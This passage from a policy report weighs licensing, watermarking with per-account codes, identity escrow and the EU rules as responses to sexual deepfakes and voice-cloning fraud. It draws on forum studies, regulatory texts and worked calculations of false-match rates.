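| Second unnamed forum, "Fakes" | +17 | No reliable estimate | 54% |
| Second unnamed forum, "Celebrities" | −65 | No reliable estimate | 17% |

Activity in the first three sections rose well above the expected level, while the changes in the other two could easily have been due to chance. The 4chan result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the test included only ten boards. In a manual check of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, so the rise there probably reflected demand for them.

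Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. But they did not follow individual users from MrDeepfakes to the three forums, and migration seems too small to explain the increase. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The first unnamed forum alone gained more than five times that number, although MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average near the end. Many of the requests on 4chan were for pictures of girlfriends, colleagues and classmates, which MrDeepfakes did not allow.

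Better technology could explain much of the growth. Better generators mostly affect the deepfake sections, so activity in ordinary pornography sections cannot show how much deepfake activity would have grown as generators improved. Alibaba released Wan in early 2025, weeks before activity on the first unnamed forum began to rise in mid-March. The rise also began before the House vote, though Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have been anticipating the law or reacting to new British rules for websites.

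The study is good evidence that sexual deepfakes did not decline on these forums after the law passed and the best-known site closed. But it can't be used to estimate m, the share of misuse that moved elsewhere, because nobody knows how much misuse the law and the closure initially stopped.

It is also only indirect evidence about licensing. The Take It Down Act increased the punishment for publishing a deepfake but did nothing to identify people who make one. The closure of MrDeepfakes removed a place to share deepfakes but did not restrict the generators. Medeiros and colleagues found people on 4chan who dismissed the Act because they had not heard of any arrests, and others who had moved to private encrypted groups that they believed it did not cover. The Act applies to people who share the images and to the sites that host them, so it mostly does not cover those who request deepfakes,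 teach others to make them or advertise the tools.

### When Civitai removed models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai, a large public library of image models, removed models that imitated real people. Most of these were small add-on files that adapt a general model to produce one person's face. The removal restricted tools, so it is a closer parallel to licensing than the closure of MrDeepfakes is.

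Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise in July and August in 4chan users' mentions of models, add-ons and places to get them, which they describe as "possible displacement". Their data begin on 9 June, after the removal, so they cannot compare the summer with the months before it. Some users did look elsewhere. One who was still looking in July complained that people now had to make their own models privately, and that models of two famous women could not be found.

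By early 2026 the removed models were easy to find again. Cui and colleagues collected 1,451 links to models whose publishers described them as sexual, and nearly all the links led to a single public archive. Of the models there, 63% had been deleted at least once from the library that first published them, but people could still download them. Users could therefore keep working with a familiar tool after it was deleted.

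Deleting models of particular people also does little to protect private individuals. Almost all the sexual models that imitated a specific person were of famous women, who have many pictures online. Someone who wants to target a classmate can often use a general model instead.

### Casual offenders and easy services

Licensing could still deter some people. Running a model privately requires installing software, learning how it works and having suitable hardware. Video models require about three times as much graphics memory as image models, which Cui and colleagues say puts them out of many users' reach. Someone acting on impulse may never do all that. If most offenders act on impulse, a modest obstacle on easy-to-use services could prevent a lot of harm, even though skilled users would avoid it.

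School cases support this argument. Nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported since 2023 that pupils used AI undressing tools on classmates, according to Medeiros and colleagues, and at least 600 victims have been identified. One case in North America involved more than 60 alleged victims. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the pupils used a website or app instead of a downloaded model, but websites and apps are the obvious choice for a teenager. Users upload a photograph and click, and some services charge as little as $0.06 a picture.

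Such services are also easy to find. Investigators identified more than 100 undressing apps in the Apple and Google app stores. Medeiros and colleagues searched six Reddit forums about sexual AI content and found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned at least one of 54 commercial undressing products. Only one of these posts and comments mentioned consent. Two-thirds included a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits when someone else signed up.

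Many would-be offenders on 4chan depend on others to make deepfakes for them. Cui and colleagues matched faces in the requests with faces in the deepfakes posted in the same thread, and found a response to 22.6% of requests. If everyone turned away by a licensed service made one request on that board and then gave up, m would be about 0.23, so most of the benefit would remain. The true response rate is probably higher, because the software could not match unclear faces, and persistent users can ask again. But many new requests might overwhelm the people who answer them.

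Medeiros and colleagues report a far lower rate on the other 4chan board, where 62 of 17,702 requests for images received a response. They worked from text alone, so they must have missed many responses. Both studies nevertheless suggest that most people who ask a stranger for a deepfake don't get one.

Some forum users learn to make their own deepfakes. Of 172 named users who posted deepfakes on the board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 71 had first done something else there, such as chatting or asking for help. Before they started posting deepfakes, 40 of the 71 had exchanged messages with someone who taught others. This does not prove that the teaching turned them into producers, because people who already intended to make deepfakes would be the most likely to ask for advice. Named users also wrote fewer than 5% of the comments, so they may not be typical.

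The argument for licensing is weakest for commercial undressing services. These services run on a company's computers and could check every customer, but their owners profit from the misuse that a licence is meant to prevent, so they would have little reason to apply the rule honestly. There is also no sensible eligibility test for a product whose main purpose is to make fake nude images of strangers. A government that can force such a company to license its users could presumably force it to close, which would protect victims without creating a list of customers.

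Licensing makes more sense for general-purpose generators, where most use is lawful. But blocking requests to undress real people would also stop casual offenders, so the argument that friction deters them supports blocking at least as much as it supports licensing.

### Downloadable voice models

No comparable count seems to exist for cloned voices. The three forum studies measured images and videos, and the FBI's fraud figures do not separate hosted voice generators from private ones. Fraudsters also have no reason to post their recordings on public forums, where researchers could collect them.

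When Consumer Reports tested hosted voice-cloning products from six companies in 2025, four accepted a ticked box as proof of the speaker's consent, so fraudsters had little need for a private model. Even if downloaded voice models account for little fraud, that may be because fraudsters haven't needed them yet, rather than because the models are too difficult to use or unconvincing. A strict licence for hosted services would give fraudsters a reason to try them.

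The distinction between casual and committed offenders is probably less useful for fraud. A pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate might lose interest after an hour, but a gang that expects to make thousands of dollars can pay someone to set up a private model once and then use it for every call. Prank calls and bullying with cloned voices are more like the school cases, and a small obstacle might prevent many of them.

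### Identity checks on rented computers

Some of the guides that 4chan users shared for running open-weight models involved renting a powerful computer over the internet. Checking the identity of people who rent computers this way could bring part of this private use back under control.

The United States proposed such a check on 29 January 2024. American companies that rent out computing power, and their foreign resellers, would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks, according to the law firms Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) and Arnold & Porter (*Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The proposal covered any service on which customers could run software of their choice, including free trials (Cozen O'Connor, *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes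 a New KYC Rule*, 2024). The AGORA database of AI laws and policies listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, in an entry based on a copy from March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*), and there seems to be no final version.

The proposal was about national security. Nover's *Banking rules are coming to AI* describes its purpose as stopping foreign groups from using American computers to attack infrastructure or train large models. An American making deepfakes of a neighbour would not have had to show ID. A foreigner doing the same would have passed the check without triggering a report, because making deepfakes takes far less computing power than training a large model.

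Lawmakers could extend the rule to all customers. Rental companies would then know who had rented each computer but not what they made with it, unless the companies also inspected customers' files. Hospitals, law firms and other businesses rent the same machines for confidential work and would object strongly to such inspections. The rule would also miss people who use their own computers.

### Duties on model libraries and pressure on payments

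Model libraries are a more promising place for controls, because far fewer people publish models than use them. Of the sexual models in the public archive, 99.6% had originally appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. A library could require anyone who publishes a model of a real person to verify their own identity and prove that the person depicted had agreed. This would license publishers without requiring millions of ordinary users to get a licence.

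The check would have to happen before publication, because many deleted models remain available. Cui and colleagues recommend screening uploads and banning accounts that publish harmful models. Stricter libraries could still lose publishers to file-sharing sites, which 4chan users already rely on. Those sites are less convenient, and beginners would have more trouble finding the right file, so some people might not switch to them.

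Banks and card companies can also pressure websites. Civitai stopped taking card payments in May 2025 after its payment processor withdrew, and turned to cryptocurrency. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review earlier research on this kind of pressure and find it has had limited effect, because sites and creators usually find another way to get paid. It doesn't affect the people on 4chan who make deepfakes for free, though some of them use that work to advertise paid commissions.

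Commercial undressing services are more vulnerable because they need many small payments from casual customers. A pupil using a parent's bank card, for example, may not know how to pay in cryptocurrency. Financial rewards also drive the services' advertising. In October 2025, one of the most frequently mentioned services changed its terms so that it could cancel reward schemes and take back credits. Mentions of it on the six Reddit forums then fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. This suggests that removing the financial reward can reduce the number of people who hear about these services, although some users recommended alternatives, and less advertising may not mean fewer deepfakes.

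### The EU's ban on undressing tools

The European Union chose a ban instead of a licence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit certain systems that create realistic sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that create child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so nobody has had time to measure its results.

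A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make the prohibited material. It also breaks the rule if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. Suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, filtering requests and output, and detecting abuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026), and national authorities can take a product off the European market.

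These rules also apply to open-weight models, but less strictly in practice. When people bypass a model's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for how it released the model, including as open source. A hosted service can block the request the same day, while the developer of a downloaded model can do little more than improve the next version. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated systems, had warned in April that a ban might go too far for open-source AI. It wanted liability only for systems that lacked adequate safeguards and whose providers failed to act on misuse, and the final text takes a broadly similar approach.

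Much will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If installing a ready-made add-on from the internet counts, the developer of a general model may escape responsibility for what the modified model produces. The person who published the add-on would be a clearer target, since its purpose is often obvious from its title, but may be anonymous and outside Europe.

The ban on use applies only to "deployers" who set out to make the prohibited material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore probably does not cover a pupil who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph, though national criminal law may still apply. It probably does not cover most of Grok's bikini pictures either, because the prohibited material must show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity.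 The ban covers audio only when it is sexual, so it does not apply to someone who uses a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for money.

The European Union requires a company that sells a system meant for making realistic sexual images of real people to distribute it in a way that lets the company reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. It does not require providers to find out who their users are.

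## Watermarks that identify a tool or its user

The EU's ban on undressing tools covers a narrow range of output, but another part of the AI Act requires companies to mark almost everything their generators make, so software can recognise it as AI-made. The mark usually identifies only the tool. If a company also includes a code for the customer's account, the output can be traced to that account, which is one part of what a user licence would provide.

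### How a watermark works

A watermark is a pattern of changes to a file that people don't notice but software can detect. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's SynthID, the best-documented system for pictures. By October 2025 Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames.

SynthID uses two neural networks. The encoder marks a finished picture by slightly altering its pixels, and the decoder gives a picture a higher score if it seems to contain the mark. Google trains the two together. The encoder marks a picture, software edits it at random, for example by cropping or compressing it, and the decoder must distinguish the result from an unmarked picture. Training rewards correct answers but limits how much the encoder may change the picture's appearance.

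Google then has to choose the score that counts as a detection. It can run the decoder on thousands of pictures it knows are unmarked and set the threshold so that only one in a thousand of them exceeds it. A lower threshold would catch more damaged marks but also flag more genuine photographs.

A stronger mark survives more editing but is easier to see. Some pictures, such as logos with large areas of a single colour, are hard to mark invisibly, so a company may leave them unmarked.

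The SynthID encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image model. Other methods build the mark into the generator. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, retrained the last stage of an image generator so that every picture it produced carried the mark. They wanted the mark to stay in place after a model's release, because people who downloaded Stable Diffusion could easily switch off its original watermark.

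Audio watermarks work similarly, with changes too faint to hear. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) includes a method that shows which sections of a recording contain the mark. This could reveal a cloned sentence inserted into a genuine speech. But *SoK* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists re-recording, such as playing a clip aloud and capturing it with a microphone, as an unsolved problem.

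### Provenance metadata

Provenance metadata is a separate record that a tool attaches to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A C2PA record can show which tool made a picture, when it was made and any later edits. The tool signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the picture or the record, the check fails.

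A signed record can hold far more information than a watermark and is very unlikely to accidentally label a genuine photograph as AI-made, but it is easy to lose. A screenshot does not copy the record, and Gowal and colleagues note that metadata often disappears by accident. A picture without a C2PA record could therefore be a genuine photograph or an AI image that has lost its record.

Companies can also store a fingerprint, a short numerical summary, of every file they generate. To check a suspicious picture, they search their database for a similar fingerprint. Because the fingerprint is kept outside the file, it can't be stripped from it. But each picture added to the database raises the chance that an unrelated picture will resemble an entry, so Gowal and colleagues expect companies to delete fingerprints after a set time.

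### A code for each account

Film studios have long used watermarks to trace leaks. According to Fernandez, they mark each copy of a film differently so that they can tell who received the leaked one.

*Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same idea for AI generators. When someone opens an account, the company gives it a code, a string of ones and zeros, and stores the code in a register. The encoder then puts that code into everything the account generates. If a harmful picture turns up, the company reads the code from it and looks for the account whose code matches it most closely.

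Tracing a watermark to a user's account connects watermarking to licensing. A printer's tracking dots identify the machine, but investigators still have to find its owner, whereas an AI company would already have the account in its register. The account's usefulness would depend on the identity check at sign-up, although the company could close it without knowing the customer's name.

The Stable Signature watermarking method needs a separately trained component for each code, which *METR* (2024) considers impractical for services with millions of users. Fernandez and colleagues took about a minute on one graphics processor to train each component, so giving each of 100 million accounts its own code would take about 190 years of processor time. An encoder such as SynthID's can write any code without retraining.

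Jiang and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 100,000 users, assigning each a 64-bit code and embedding it in 100 small AI-generated pictures. The method correctly attributed at least 94% of each user's unedited pictures, and all of them for most users. Average accuracy stayed close to 100% with a million users.

### How often a match would blame the wrong person

A code read from an edited picture almost always contains errors, so the company has to accept close matches. If it allows too many errors, it will match unmarked pictures to people who had nothing to do with them.

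Suppose each account has a 48-bit code and the company declares a match when at least 41 bits agree. The decoder produces 48 bits from any picture, even an unmarked one. If those bits are like fair coin flips, the chance that 41 or more of them agree with one given user's code is:

P = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

Here C(48,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits agree. An unmarked picture has about a one in three million chance of matching a given user's code, but the company compares the picture with every code in its register. With 100 million users, the expected number of false matches is 100,000,000 × 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about 31 for each unmarked picture.

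The company has enough codes to give each user a different one, since 48 bits allow about 281 trillion. But because the system tolerates errors, each user also matches every code that differs from their own in seven bits or fewer, which is about 88 million codes. With 100 million users, each possible code would match about 31 of them on average.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes damaged marks harder to trace. The last column of this table gives the chance of tracing a marked picture to the right account if editing has given each bit a 10% chance of being wrong:

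| Length of code | Bits that must agree | Expected false matches per unmarked picture, 100 million users | Chance of tracing a damaged picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 41 | 31 | 90% |
| 48 | 44 | 0.08 | 47% |
| 48 | 48 | 0.0000004 | 0.6% |
| 64 | 58 | 0.0005 | 54% |
| 128 | 109 | 0.000000008 | 97% |

A longer code largely removes the conflict. If 109 of 128 bits must match, the company can tolerate 19 errors and still keep the chance of a false match with any one user below 10⁻¹⁵. The expected number of false matches among 100 million users is then below 10⁻⁷. But longer codes are harder to hide in a picture and to recover from it. When Jiang and colleagues lengthened their codes from 48 to 80 bits, results declined for the worst-served users.

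False matches also increase with the number of pictures checked. If a social network automatically checked a billion unmarked pictures a day against 100 million codes, even the 128-bit scheme would produce about eight false matches a day. Checking only pictures that victims or police have reported would avoid nearly all of these. A short list of suspects also reduces false matches. If the suspects were the 1,000 pupils at a school, the 48-bit code with a threshold of 41 would produce about 0.0003 false matches per picture.

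All these figures depend on the coin-flip assumption, which often fails. Fernandez and colleagues found that their decoder's bits were biased and correlated on unmarked pictures, and had to correct for this. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend setting thresholds by testing real unmarked pictures. But a test on 10,000 pictures cannot confirm an error rate much below one in 10,000, and nobody can test the 10¹⁵ pictures needed to confirm the rate for a 128-bit code. A court that hears such a rate should know that it was calculated from a formula rather than measured.

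A company could guard against error by treating the code as a lead and checking its logs to see whether that account made the picture. A match would be much stronger evidence than the code alone, but the company would have to keep records of what every customer generated.

Even a correctly read watermark can point to the wrong person. Someone may have used a stolen account, or taken a harmless AI picture from the internet and turned it into a sexual deepfake with a private model. If the original mark survived, it would lead to the person who made the harmless picture. People can also forge marks. Jiang and colleagues report that copying another user's mark is easy for someone with full access to the watermarking system but difficult for an outsider. Gowal and colleagues suggest requiring a matching fingerprint as well as the right code, so that a copied mark would not be enough.

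### How well the marks survive

SynthID performed impressively in Google's own tests. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs and set the threshold so that about one unmarked picture in 1,000 would trigger a false detection. The version that Google offers to partners detected 99.98% of the marked pictures, against 90.62% for the best of the seven rival models. It still detected 98% when several severe edits were combined. Google chose the edits, though they covered more kinds than most earlier studies did.

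Reading a code is harder than detecting that a mark exists. SynthID's code has 136 bits, and the decoder recovered 99.6% of them on average across all the edits but only 89.5% under the most severe combinations. That 10.5% error rate is close to the 10% rate in the table. The code may be nearly intact in some pictures and unreadable in others, which the average would not show.

Older methods lose more accuracy when pictures are edited. Among 100,000 users, Fernandez and colleagues could identify the right one for 98% of unedited pictures but only 40% of pictures they had cropped, brightened and compressed. They point out that someone who made three such pictures would still have about an 80% chance of being caught. This assumes that the chances are independent for each picture and that somebody reports all three.

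Jiang and colleagues report that an attacker with full access to the decoder can remove a watermark without visibly spoiling the picture, while an attacker who can only submit pictures to a detector does much more damage to the image. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. A pupil who has never heard of watermarks would probably leave the mark in place, but a fraud gang could pay someone to remove it.

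### How often companies add marks and platforms show them

Even a durable watermark is useless if the generator never adds it. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% of them and adequate deepfake labels in 8%. These are percentages of generators. The share of images with a watermark may have been higher, because a few large companies generate a great many images.

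Social media platforms have also done little with the marks they receive. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and only if they opened its description. That month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of more than 500 AI-generated test posts. Both tests took place before the European and Californian duties began.

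### The law in the EU and California

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated sound, images, video and text in a form that software can read. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

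The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out one way to comply with the legal duty, which applies whether or not a company signs the code. For most pictures, video and sound, signatories must use at least two kinds of mark, in practice signed metadata and a watermark. They must also offer a detector, normally free. By 2 February 2027, the detectors must work together so that people do not need to try each company's in turn (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026).

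By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). The 103 signatories of the section for providers include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Black Forest Labs and the voice-cloning company Resemble AI. ElevenLabs, xAI and Alibaba are not on the list.

The code of practice does not require companies to identify users. It makes fingerprints and logs optional, and it encourages signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) had asked that provenance records contain only personal data that is strictly necessary or that the user chooses to include.

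California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to generators of images, video and sound with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in their output that gives the company's name, the system, the time and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detector, which must not reveal personal information about whoever made the file. The identifier does not have to identify a user, but a company could link it to an account in its own records.

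The Californian law also includes a form of licensing, for businesses rather than individuals. A provider that licenses its generator to another company must require that company to keep the marking function. If the provider learns that the company has disabled the function, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence.

From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California must show users the provenance information they find and may not knowingly strip it out. Websites that offer generators for download may not knowingly supply ones that don't add the required disclosure. That rule could affect model libraries such as Hugging Face and Civitai, but not the copies people already have.

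Neither law requires a code for each user, but outsiders might not be able to tell if a company added one. This became a public dispute in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic said that the mark could not be traced to a person, organisation or conversation. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains why nobody outside the company can check this. A text watermark slightly favors words that a secret key selects. A company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by testing which key fits, and the text would look no different to an outsider.

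There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, and Nemecek and colleagues note that the published method behind its watermark contains no user information. They want independent auditors to examine how companies manage their keys. Image and audio watermarks would need the same kind of audit. The business press reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions in protest, so even a watermark that supposedly identifies nobody can lead some people to leave a service.

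### Which misuse each measure could reduce

A mark that identifies the tool is most useful against public deception. A platform that detected the mark in a fake video of a politician could label the video before most people saw it, without knowing who made it. It could also refuse marked advertisements in which a celebrity recommends an investment. A user licence would not warn viewers, and the police might need weeks to reach the person responsible, by which time an election could be over.

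Watermarks could also help where software checks a file before anyone relies on it. A bank that receives a photograph of a passport could run it through the common detectors and reject it if they find an AI generator's watermark. This would stop some of the forged documents that FinCEN warned about, but only those made with tools that add watermarks.

Labeling a sexual deepfake as AI-generated does very little for the victim, because the picture can humiliate her even if her classmates know it is fake. A user-specific watermark could show which pupil made it, if he used a hosted service with an account in his own name. The school or the police could then act, and the service could ban him. But the picture would already exist, so a filter that blocked the request would have protected her better.

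Watermarks are even less useful to someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone. A frightened grandparent has no detector, and the watermark may not survive the phone line. A phone company could in principle scan calls live, but it would have to analyse everybody's private conversations. If the victim has no recording, investigators can't use a watermark to trace the call afterwards. An identifying code might help when recordings exist, as they did for the fake Biden robocall, although phone company records were enough in that case.

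The two measures also affect lawful users' privacy differently. A mark that identifies only the tool does not require users to prove their identity, but a code for each account links all the pictures a customer publishes. Anyone able to read the codes could discover that two anonymous pictures came from the same account, even without access to the register of names. Jiang and colleagues suggest that only the company or another trusted body should be able to read the codes. SynthID's design makes this possible because detecting the mark and reading the code are separate steps, so a public detector could report only whether a mark is present.

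Neither a licence nor a watermark covers output from a private model that adds no mark. Such models probably made more than half of the sexual deepfakes on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied. A developer could use a method such as Stable Signature to give each registered downloader a copy of a model that adds a unique code to its pictures. But if one downloader shared that copy, every picture that other people made with it would carry the first downloader's code.

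## Credentials that hide a user's identity until a court orders it revealed

A code hidden in a picture can lead investigators to an account, and a company that checks ID already knows whose account it is. An escrowed identity would keep the name from the company. Users would be anonymous in ordinary use, but a court could order the name of someone who misused the generator to be revealed. Cryptographers worked out how to build such a system in the 1990s. It is harder to decide who should be able to reveal a user's identity, and for which offences.

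### How the credential works

Kilian and Petrank (1998), in *Identity Escrow*, give the example of a car park. The owner needs to know that a driver is entitled to enter, but not who the driver is. But if someone commits a murder there one night, the police have good reason to find out who was inside.

For an image generator, an issuer such as a passport office would check a person's documents once and put a credential, essentially a set of secret numbers, on their phone. The AI service would check that the credential was valid without learning whose it was. It would also keep a sealed record of the holder's identity that only an opening authority could unseal.

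One way to do this is with a group signature, which the cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Unlike an ordinary digital signature, such as the one on a C2PA record, it confirms that a member of a group signed without showing which one. A designated authority can find out who it was. Here the group would be everyone with a licence.

A simplified version of a scheme that Kilian and Petrank describe works as follows. The issuer records a number T, the tag, for each licence holder. The opening authority picks a secret key x and publishes Y = gˣ, where g is a fixed public number and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. For each signature, the user's phone picks a new random number r and seals the tag as a pair of numbers:

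A = gʳ and B = T × Yʳ

The authority unseals the tag T by computing B / Aˣ, which works because Aˣ = gʳˣ = Yʳ. Since r changes every time, an outsider cannot tell whether two pairs came from the same person. The signature also includes a proof that the sealed tag belongs to a genuine credential, so a user can't seal a meaningless number. Anyone who found a way to work out x from Y could unseal the tags, including those in records copied years earlier.

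Users should digitally sign each picture as well as logging in, because otherwise a dishonest service could take a picture from elsewhere and claim that a particular user had made it. In *Lacan*, a design for accountable anonymous internet traffic, Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues (2026) point out a similar weakness in several earlier systems, where the recipient could report a whole session without identifying the offending message. An AI service could avoid this by sending the picture's fingerprint to the user's phone and releasing the picture only after the phone had signed it. The watermark would then need to carry only a reference number for the signature.

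Complete anonymity would also make abuse harder to notice. If every signature looks unrelated to the others, the service cannot tell that one person has asked for forty nude pictures of classmates, or block that person afterwards. Takada and colleagues use "traceable" signatures, which let the authority release a number that links all of one offender's signatures. A service could use that number to block the offender without learning their name.

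### Splitting the opening key

Anyone who held the whole key x could unseal every user's tag. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key among several bodies so that a chosen number of them must cooperate to recover it.

Suppose the secret is 42 and any three of five bodies should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random curve that starts at 42, such as:

q(z) = 42 + 7z + 3z²

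The five bodies receive the curve's values at z = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 52, 68, 90, 118 and 152. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three bodies can calculate its value at z = 0. The first three would calculate 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42. Two bodies cannot do this, because curves with many different values at z = 0 pass through any two points. Real systems again use remainders after division by a prime, and two pieces then give no information about the secret.

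A three-of-five split protects against theft and loss. If each body independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the probability that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single authority. The same calculation applies to bodies losing their pieces. But the chances would not be independent if one government appointed and funded all five. The bodies might include a court, a data protection regulator and a civil liberties group, preferably in more than one country, though cross-border cooperation would slow urgent cases.

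The bodies should avoid putting the whole key together, because whoever did so could unseal every tag. Each can apply its own piece to one sealed tag, and combining three of the results unseals only that tag. The pieces could stay offline the rest of the time. Kilian and Petrank suggest keeping an escrow agent's hardware in a bank vault until someone needs it.

In the scheme above, unsealing produces the tag T, and only the issuer knows whose tag it is. Kilian and Petrank see this as a weakness if the issuer refuses to help or no longer exists, but also as a possible extra layer of protection. A corrupt opening authority would also need a corrupt issuer to identify a user.

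Software could not decide when to reveal a user's identity. In Takada and colleagues' design, a user loses anonymity only after breaking a rule that a computer can check as a yes-or-no question, such as a ban on words from a published list. But whether a picture is a sexual deepfake depends partly on whether the person shown agreed to it, and no program can determine that from the file. A court would have to hear evidence, so a system that relies on court orders depends on the quality of the courts as well as on the mathematics.

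### From a complaint to a name

Suppose a pupil uses a hosted generator to make a sexual picture of a classmate and sends it to a group chat. Police would need all of the following steps to get his name and prove that he made it:

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The victim reports the picture | She does not know it exists, or is too ashamed to tell anyone |
| Police open a case and obtain a copy | They give the case low priority |
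| The AI company matches the picture to a signature | It came from a private model, or editing destroyed the watermark |
| The company still has the signature | It deleted the record on schedule |
| A judge approves the opening | The evidence is too weak, or the company is abroad |
| Three of the five bodies unseal the tag | They object, respond slowly or have lost their pieces |
| The issuer matches the tag to a name | It has closed, or it accepted forged documents |
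| Police show that the holder made the picture | He had lent his phone, or somebody had stolen it |

If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would succeed in 43% of cases. The first two are probably much less reliable. With invented success rates of 30% for reporting, 50% for police action and 90% for each of the other six steps, the figure drops to 8%. This is roughly p, the chance of punishment in the deterrence model, before accounting for the outcome of any trial.

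A company that kept its customers' names unsealed would not need the five bodies or the issuer. Removing those two steps raises the figure from 8% to only about 10%. If the bodies were competent, sealing the names would make only a few more cases untraceable, because most would fail at an earlier step.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential also hides its holder's name, but nobody can use it to reveal that name later. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose it in *Personhood credentials* as a way to prove that an account belongs to a real person, not an AI system. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder uses a different pseudonym at each service. Even if the issuer and all the services pooled their records, they could not link the pseudonyms to each other or to the person.

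| Arrangement | What the AI service sees | Can it keep a banned person out? | Who can find out the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary identity check | Name and document | Yes | The company, and anyone who obtains its records |
| Escrowed identity | A valid credential | Yes, with pseudonyms or traceable signatures | The opening bodies and the issuer together |
| Personhood credential | A pseudonym | Yes | Nobody |

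A personhood credential would be enough to block repeat offenders, such as the nine heaviest users in the Delft study of Grok. It would also stop a fraud gang from opening a thousand accounts with one set of documents, though the gang could still pay other people for theirs. But it wouldn't identify an offender for a victim to sue or the police to question. The choice between the two credentials therefore depends on how much of a licence's benefit comes from excluding offenders and how much from punishing them.

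*Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) notes that users stay anonymous only if more than one person could have shown the same facts about themselves. This limit applies to all these credentials. A licence that revealed its holder's profession, age and home town might identify a forensic artist in a small town even without a court order.

### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) created a digital identity wallet, a phone app that could carry out the first part of such a scheme. A government would confirm the user's identity, and the user could then prove selected facts, such as being over 18, to a service, or sign in under a pseudonym. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) describes how those pseudonyms could work.

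The wallet is meant to protect pseudonyms permanently, which makes it closer to a personhood credential than to escrow. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works welcomed draft rules meant to stop anyone from tracing a pseudonym to a legal identity. To use the wallet for escrowed AI licences, a government would have to add a way to reveal who is behind a pseudonym, and would probably face strong opposition from groups that had campaigned to keep pseudonyms untraceable.

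Every member state was supposed to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026, but only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that he expected the wallet in the first half of 2027. The European Commission was still working on certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Germany plans to release its app in January.

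Some privacy groups doubt that the safeguards are good enough. They told Euronews that a system designed to protect privacy could make Europeans easier to track. In October, experts advising the German parliament warned of "over-identification", according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026). Once proof of identity is easy to request, many services may ask for it without needing it. In *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, their statement to the parliament for epicenter.works, Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026) say that the German bill lacks essential limits. The wallet is optional, so an AI licence that depended on it would also need an alternative for people who chose not to get a wallet.

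### The Clipper chip

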